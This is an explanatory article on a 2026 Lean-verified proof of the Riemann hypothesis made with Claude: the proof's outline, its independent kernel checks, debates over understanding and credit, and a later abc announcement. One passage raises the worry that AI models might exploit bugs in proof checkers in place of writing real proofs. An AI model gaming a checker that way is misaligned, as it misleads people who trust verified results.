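Alpöge did have a version in ordinary language, which Claude had drafted, but he chose not to publish it. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of 'slop.'" He also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, said the page count surprised him more than the claim did.

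The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge wrote that he had discussed the timing with the company's leadership, and he rejected the cynical interpretation. Readers could check the proof without trusting his motives or the company's.

### The argument in outline

Alpöge's proof turns the Riemann hypothesis into a question about how high a certain sum over the primes can rise. An illustrated guide, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), uses this quantity:

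G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The constant γ is about 0.577. If the hypothesis is true, G(y) is always within about 0.046√y of log 2π, which is about 1.838. For y = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and G(10) is about 1.861. This differs from log 2π by 0.023, well inside the limit of 0.146.

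Each zero of the zeta function with real part β adds to G a wave whose height grows like y^β. A zero with real part 0.6 would therefore eventually push G far beyond its limit. When y is 10²⁰, y^0.6 is a hundred times √y.

The proof rules out such rises by adding up sums like G, with positive weights, and showing that the total never exceeds x^(1/2 + 9ε) for any x between Y and Y^(3/2). Here ε can be arbitrarily small and Y arbitrarily large. Because the weights are positive, waves from different functions in the total cannot cancel, so a zero with real part above 1/2 would push the total past this limit. Zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of the line with real part 1/2, so this also excludes zeros to the left of it.

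Proving that limit is by far the hardest part. Alpöge wrote that the argument descends from Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems by using polynomials that vanish many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

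### The first day of checks

Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, downloaded the files and published a log of his checks as they finished. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives most of the times below, in UTC:

| Finished | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November, 16:43 | Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Replaying every file through Lean's own kernel | Accepted all of them |
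| 19:05 | Nanoda, an independently written kernel, on the whole proof | Accepted it after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | Con-leche, the checker that comes with its own proof of soundness | Accepted it after about three minutes |
| 21:19 | Con-leche's comparison of the five theorems with the original statements | Confirmed all five |
| About 21:55 | Lean4lean, another independent kernel, file by file | Accepted all of them |
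| 21 November, 13:55 | Review by the Lean and Mathlib communities | Endorsed the proof |

Sutherland also confirmed that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. His copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the definitions the proof relies on.

Neither of the two apparent failures was a rejection. Lean4lean stopped on five files when it reached its default step limit, and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The version of con-leche that came with the latest release of Lean could not read the proof because it did not support one kind of definition, which the newer version in the table did support.

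Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled the code after Sutherland. A build inside a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, produced exactly the same exported proof as the first build, which makes it very unlikely that malicious code in the archive had interfered with the result. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own full check, which finished on 21 November. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it found no errors either.

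Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Claude had also written con-leche. Relying on Claude's reports alone would be a serious weakness, but readers can rerun the checks because Sutherland published his logs and the exported proof, along with digital fingerprints to confirm that they have the same files. Anyone who distrusts con-leche can use nanoda instead. Sutherland estimates that the fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes less than four minutes on a large machine.

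### Comparing the theorem with the hypothesis

The kernels could not confirm that the theorem in the archive was the real Riemann hypothesis. Checking this was easier than usual because Alpöge had not written the main statement. It was already in Mathlib, and the journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it sixteen months earlier.

Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are the trivial zeros, which the hypothesis has always excluded. The zeta function is infinite at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary value there. Excluding s = 1 keeps that value from affecting the statement.

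Volunteers then wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Comparator, a program that checks a proof against a statement the proof's author did not supply, and con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the volunteers' statement.

The statements about Dirichlet L-functions needed more care because they came from the release itself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them by removing one condition at a time. For example, they cover only zeros whose real part is greater than 0. Without this condition, which is easy to mistake for a loophole, the statements would be false, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros with real part exactly 0.

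On 21 November the two communities endorsed the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressing "full confidence" in it. They organised the paper around four questions that Kevin Buzzard had posted nine days earlier for anyone assessing AI-written Lean code. A few slow runs had not finished by the next morning, including Comparator's own run of the kernels, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. By then Lean's kernel had replayed every file and four independent kernels had accepted the exported proof, so the remaining runs were extra checks. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero".

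People also began to build on the theorem at once, the usual sign of general acceptance. One group combined it with an existing formal proof to obtain Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. Mathematicians had known for decades that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The combined proof passed a complete Comparator run within two days of Alpöge's announcement.

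### Why it took a day and no referees

A referee normally judges whether each step of a proof follows, but no referee could have done this for Alpöge's archive. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through its 17 million lines, and would understand very little of them. Nanoda checked them in less than half an hour, because confirming that each step obeys the rules of Lean's logic does not require understanding the argument.

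The speed also depended on recently finished work. Joachim Breitner, who created con-leche, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that in the summer AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen any AI do this unless asked to, but he thought the real remedy was a checker that people could prove correct. He had only just built one when the Riemann proof arrived. If Alpöge had published in July, around the time of the false Collatz disproof, a cautious reader would have had good reason to wait longer.

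It also helped that the Riemann hypothesis is easy to state formally, needing only a definition of the zeta function and one short sentence. By contrast, the Yang–Mills committee had to write new tests, which took weeks, because OpenAI's formal theorem was too weak. OpenAI's October release shows the risk of not fixing the statement beforehand. Buzzard, writing for the Xena Project, counted about 290 papers in that release with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its Lean file proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have been misled.

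Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. Readers of the Riemann proof cannot be misled in this way, because Alpöge chose to publish no prose, but they also have no written argument to follow.

### A human proof on the same day

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Vakil wrote that it was "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, the number theorist who had commented on Mochizuki's papers, had been reading the draft closely for months and thought it looked good so far. Masullo was to spend a year at Stanford polishing the text, but Alpöge's announcement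 led Vakil to release it immediately.

About eight hours later Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in the draft with the help of different AI models. The problems may be repairable, so they do not prove that Masullo's approach fails. But a respected expert had spent months on Masullo's proof and could offer only a favourable impression, and readers raised doubts about it within a day. In the same time, Alpöge's result went from an announcement that most mathematicians would have doubted to an established theorem.

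In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), on the blog Persiflage, Frank Calegari argued that the post was a mistake because it implied an endorsement by the society's president and gave the press a battle between humans and machines to write about. Alpöge's announcement pushed another group to hurry out unfinished papers, as he and Buckmaster had done in September because OpenAI was about to announce.

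### Whether a checked proof is enough

The Association for Human Mathematics, which wants research to be independent of AI companies, objected on the day of the announcement. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) accuses the companies of valuing technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding. The group argued that nobody could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. It also warned that scientific power was becoming concentrated in a few companies and called for democratic oversight of them.

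The point about certainty is the weakest. The group made it before results from the independent kernels were in, and hardly any refereed proof meets a standard of full certainty. Hales's referees stopped after four years, 99 per cent certain. The complaint about responsibility is stronger. Wiles could answer his referees' questions, whereas Alpöge, who has put his name to the theorem, could not yet answer every such question about the proof, by his own account. People need those answers to learn why the hypothesis is true, though not to know that it is.

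The group's worry about dependence is also hard to dismiss. Alpöge used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders could check his result but did not have access to the model he used to produce it. The European Mathematical Society had made the same complaint about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September.

Calegari shares the association's view that understanding is the goal, and he tells his students that mathematics is not a race to prove things "by button pressing". But he called the result amazing and looked forward to learning the proof as mathematicians work together to understand it. He described AI-assisted proofs as a new kind of intellectual achievement and expected today's quarrels over recognition to seem peculiar soon. He thinks people who want to understand mathematics have much to look forward to, though this is the wrong time to seek personal glory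 from theorems.

He and the association disagree mainly about what will happen next. If mathematicians turn the code into ideas they can use, the proof will have advanced the subject much as earlier breakthroughs did, though in a different order. If they don't, perhaps because the next announcement arrives before they finish, the association's complaint that the proof does not advance understanding will look much stronger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expected the proof to stand, thought distilling its ideas would take years.

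### The Clay Mathematics Institute's response

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the institute's prize problems. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, the institute called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and accepted that software had verified the proof, but expected that reaching "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous.

The institute acknowledged that it wrote its prize rules when formal verification was far less developed, but said that their principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" still hold. It also defended the unhurried pace of its evaluations.

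That wording matters because specialists were willing to treat the hypothesis as proved within a day, although none of them could explain the proof. There is already a consensus that the theorem is true, but the institute ties acceptance to understanding, so it still has a reason to wait. Further kernel runs cannot change that.

Alpöge published his argument on his own website, but the prize rules require publication in a refereed outlet followed by at least two years of scrutiny. The institute can relax the requirement for a refereed outlet. Alpöge plans to write the argument up properly once he has simplified it. Even if a journal published it at the beginning of 2027, the institute could not award the prize before 2029.

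It is also unclear who should receive the prize. Under the rules, it matters whether a solution depends crucially on someone else's earlier insight, and Alpöge credits the decisive insight to a computer program. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do (Forshaw 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

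### Attempts to make the proof readable

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof the day after the announcement and a 265-page version a day later. He restricted it to the zeta function and aimed for the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language. It does not prove any of the thirteen outright, and Rubinstein lists what he still has to write. A specialist can use the guide to see how the parts of the proof fit together, but still has to trust the Lean code for the hardest ones.

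On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted *grh-lean*, a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original's length, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. Rubinstein and Sutherland each checked the compact edition within days. It passed a complete Comparator run with six kernels, which took five hours on Rubinstein's machines.

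The reduction is good evidence that most of the 17 million lines came from the way the agents worked and were not needed to prove the theorem. The compact proof is about 3 per cent as long as Mathlib, so a team of specialists could realistically study all of it, though that would be a large job.

The illustrated guide separates the final part of the argument from the rest. Lean checks that the limit on the prime sums implies the hypothesis, and this check does not depend on how Alpöge proves the limit. A reader trained in classical analysis can therefore learn the last steps without the theory behind the first ones. Readers could similarly divide Helfgott's proof into a main argument and a computation.

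Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and Claude helped Sernau shorten the proof. So the first steps towards understanding relied on the same few companies that worried the Association for Human Mathematics. But once a person understands an explanation, the knowledge no longer depends on the software that helped write it, while the ability to produce the next proof still depends on such software.

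### The abc announcement of 7 December

On Monday 7 December, 17 days after the Riemann announcement, Alpöge wrote on X that he and an unnamed colleague had proved the abc conjecture by working "heavily heavily" with Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) lists several other results from the same post, including Vojta's conjecture, which generalises abc, and a new proof of an extended Riemann hypothesis. The Polish mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki called the day the most significant in the modern era of number theory.

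Some of the claims strengthen existing theorems. Roth's theorem limits how closely fractions can approximate certain irrational numbers. It implies, for example, that only finitely many fractions p/q lie within 1/q^2.1 of the cube root of 2. But Roth's proof gives no limit on how large q can be, so nobody can tell when a search has found them all. Gerd Faltings's proof of the Mordell conjecture in the 1980s similarly showed that certain equations have only finitely many solutions in fractions, without providing a way to list them. Alpöge announced effective versions of both theorems, which would supply the missing limits.

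He attributed all the results to one insight, finding "the right definition". A single idea could plausibly yield so many theorems, since number theorists had known for decades that a sufficiently explicit version of abc would give an effective Mordell theorem. Alpöge also wrote of some of the results, "I am certain Scholze and collaborators were there first!" The new claim therefore raised questions about credit before anyone could examine the mathematics.

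Hürriyet Daily News reported on 9 December that the release consisted of 41 Lean files. The files state the theorems, but each contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Daniel Litt, who had checked OpenAI's unit-distance proof in May, pointed out that the proofs were missing but expected them to follow shortly. Alpöge promised that they would be out soon.

Outsiders could still compile the files and compare each statement with the conjecture it is supposed to express. This is quick for abc, which involves only whole numbers and their prime factors, but much harder for Vojta's conjecture, which takes a good deal of modern geometry to state. Outsiders could also look for counterexamples. If a file gave an explicit bound on c in terms of the radical, a single triple that broke the bound would refute it. But a statement could survive these tests because it is true, even if nobody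 had proved it, and most number theorists already believed abc.

The technology writer Aakash Gupta compared the release to Robert Hooke's 1676 publication of his law of springs as an anagram, which staked his claim without revealing the law. Hooke's anagram was stronger evidence than Alpöge's 41 files, because unscrambling it later showed what he had already known. The files state the claims but omit the proofs, so they would look the same whether Alpöge had finished every proof or none. To show that he already had the proofs, he could have published a digital fingerprint or an encrypted copy of the complete code.

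The best reason to believe the announcement was Alpöge's record. His counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and his proof of the Riemann hypothesis were both correct. Litt's confidence was therefore reasonable, but it rested on trust in a person, and the same kind of trust kept Voevodsky's errors from being found for years.

### Two claims to the same conjecture

Mochizuki's 2012 papers contained his whole argument, more than 500 pages, so readers could start looking for mistakes immediately. Vesselin Dimitrov found a faulty estimate within two months, and several people independently got stuck at Corollary 3.12. Alpöge's 2026 files did not include his argument, so nobody could find a mistake in it in the first days after his announcement. He had, however, committed himself to an exact formal statement, and software could accept or reject a proof of it.

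Mochizuki's theory depends on many new objects, and his supporters have always told critics that they have not understood these objects properly. Alpöge also credited a new definition. But if a definition appears only inside a Lean proof, nobody has to understand it to trust the theorem, because a badly chosen one would leave the author unable to finish the proof. Readers would have to study only the definitions in the theorem's statement, and for abc those are elementary.

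If Alpöge and his colleague release complete Lean code, specialists should be able to settle whether it proves abc about as quickly as they settled the Riemann hypothesis. If the two release only prose, they will be asking number theorists to work through an unfamiliar theory, as Mochizuki did, and an AI will have written much of the text. By 9 December they had released neither. Number theorists could by then use the Riemann hypothesis in a proof without comment, but they still had to list abc as an assumption.
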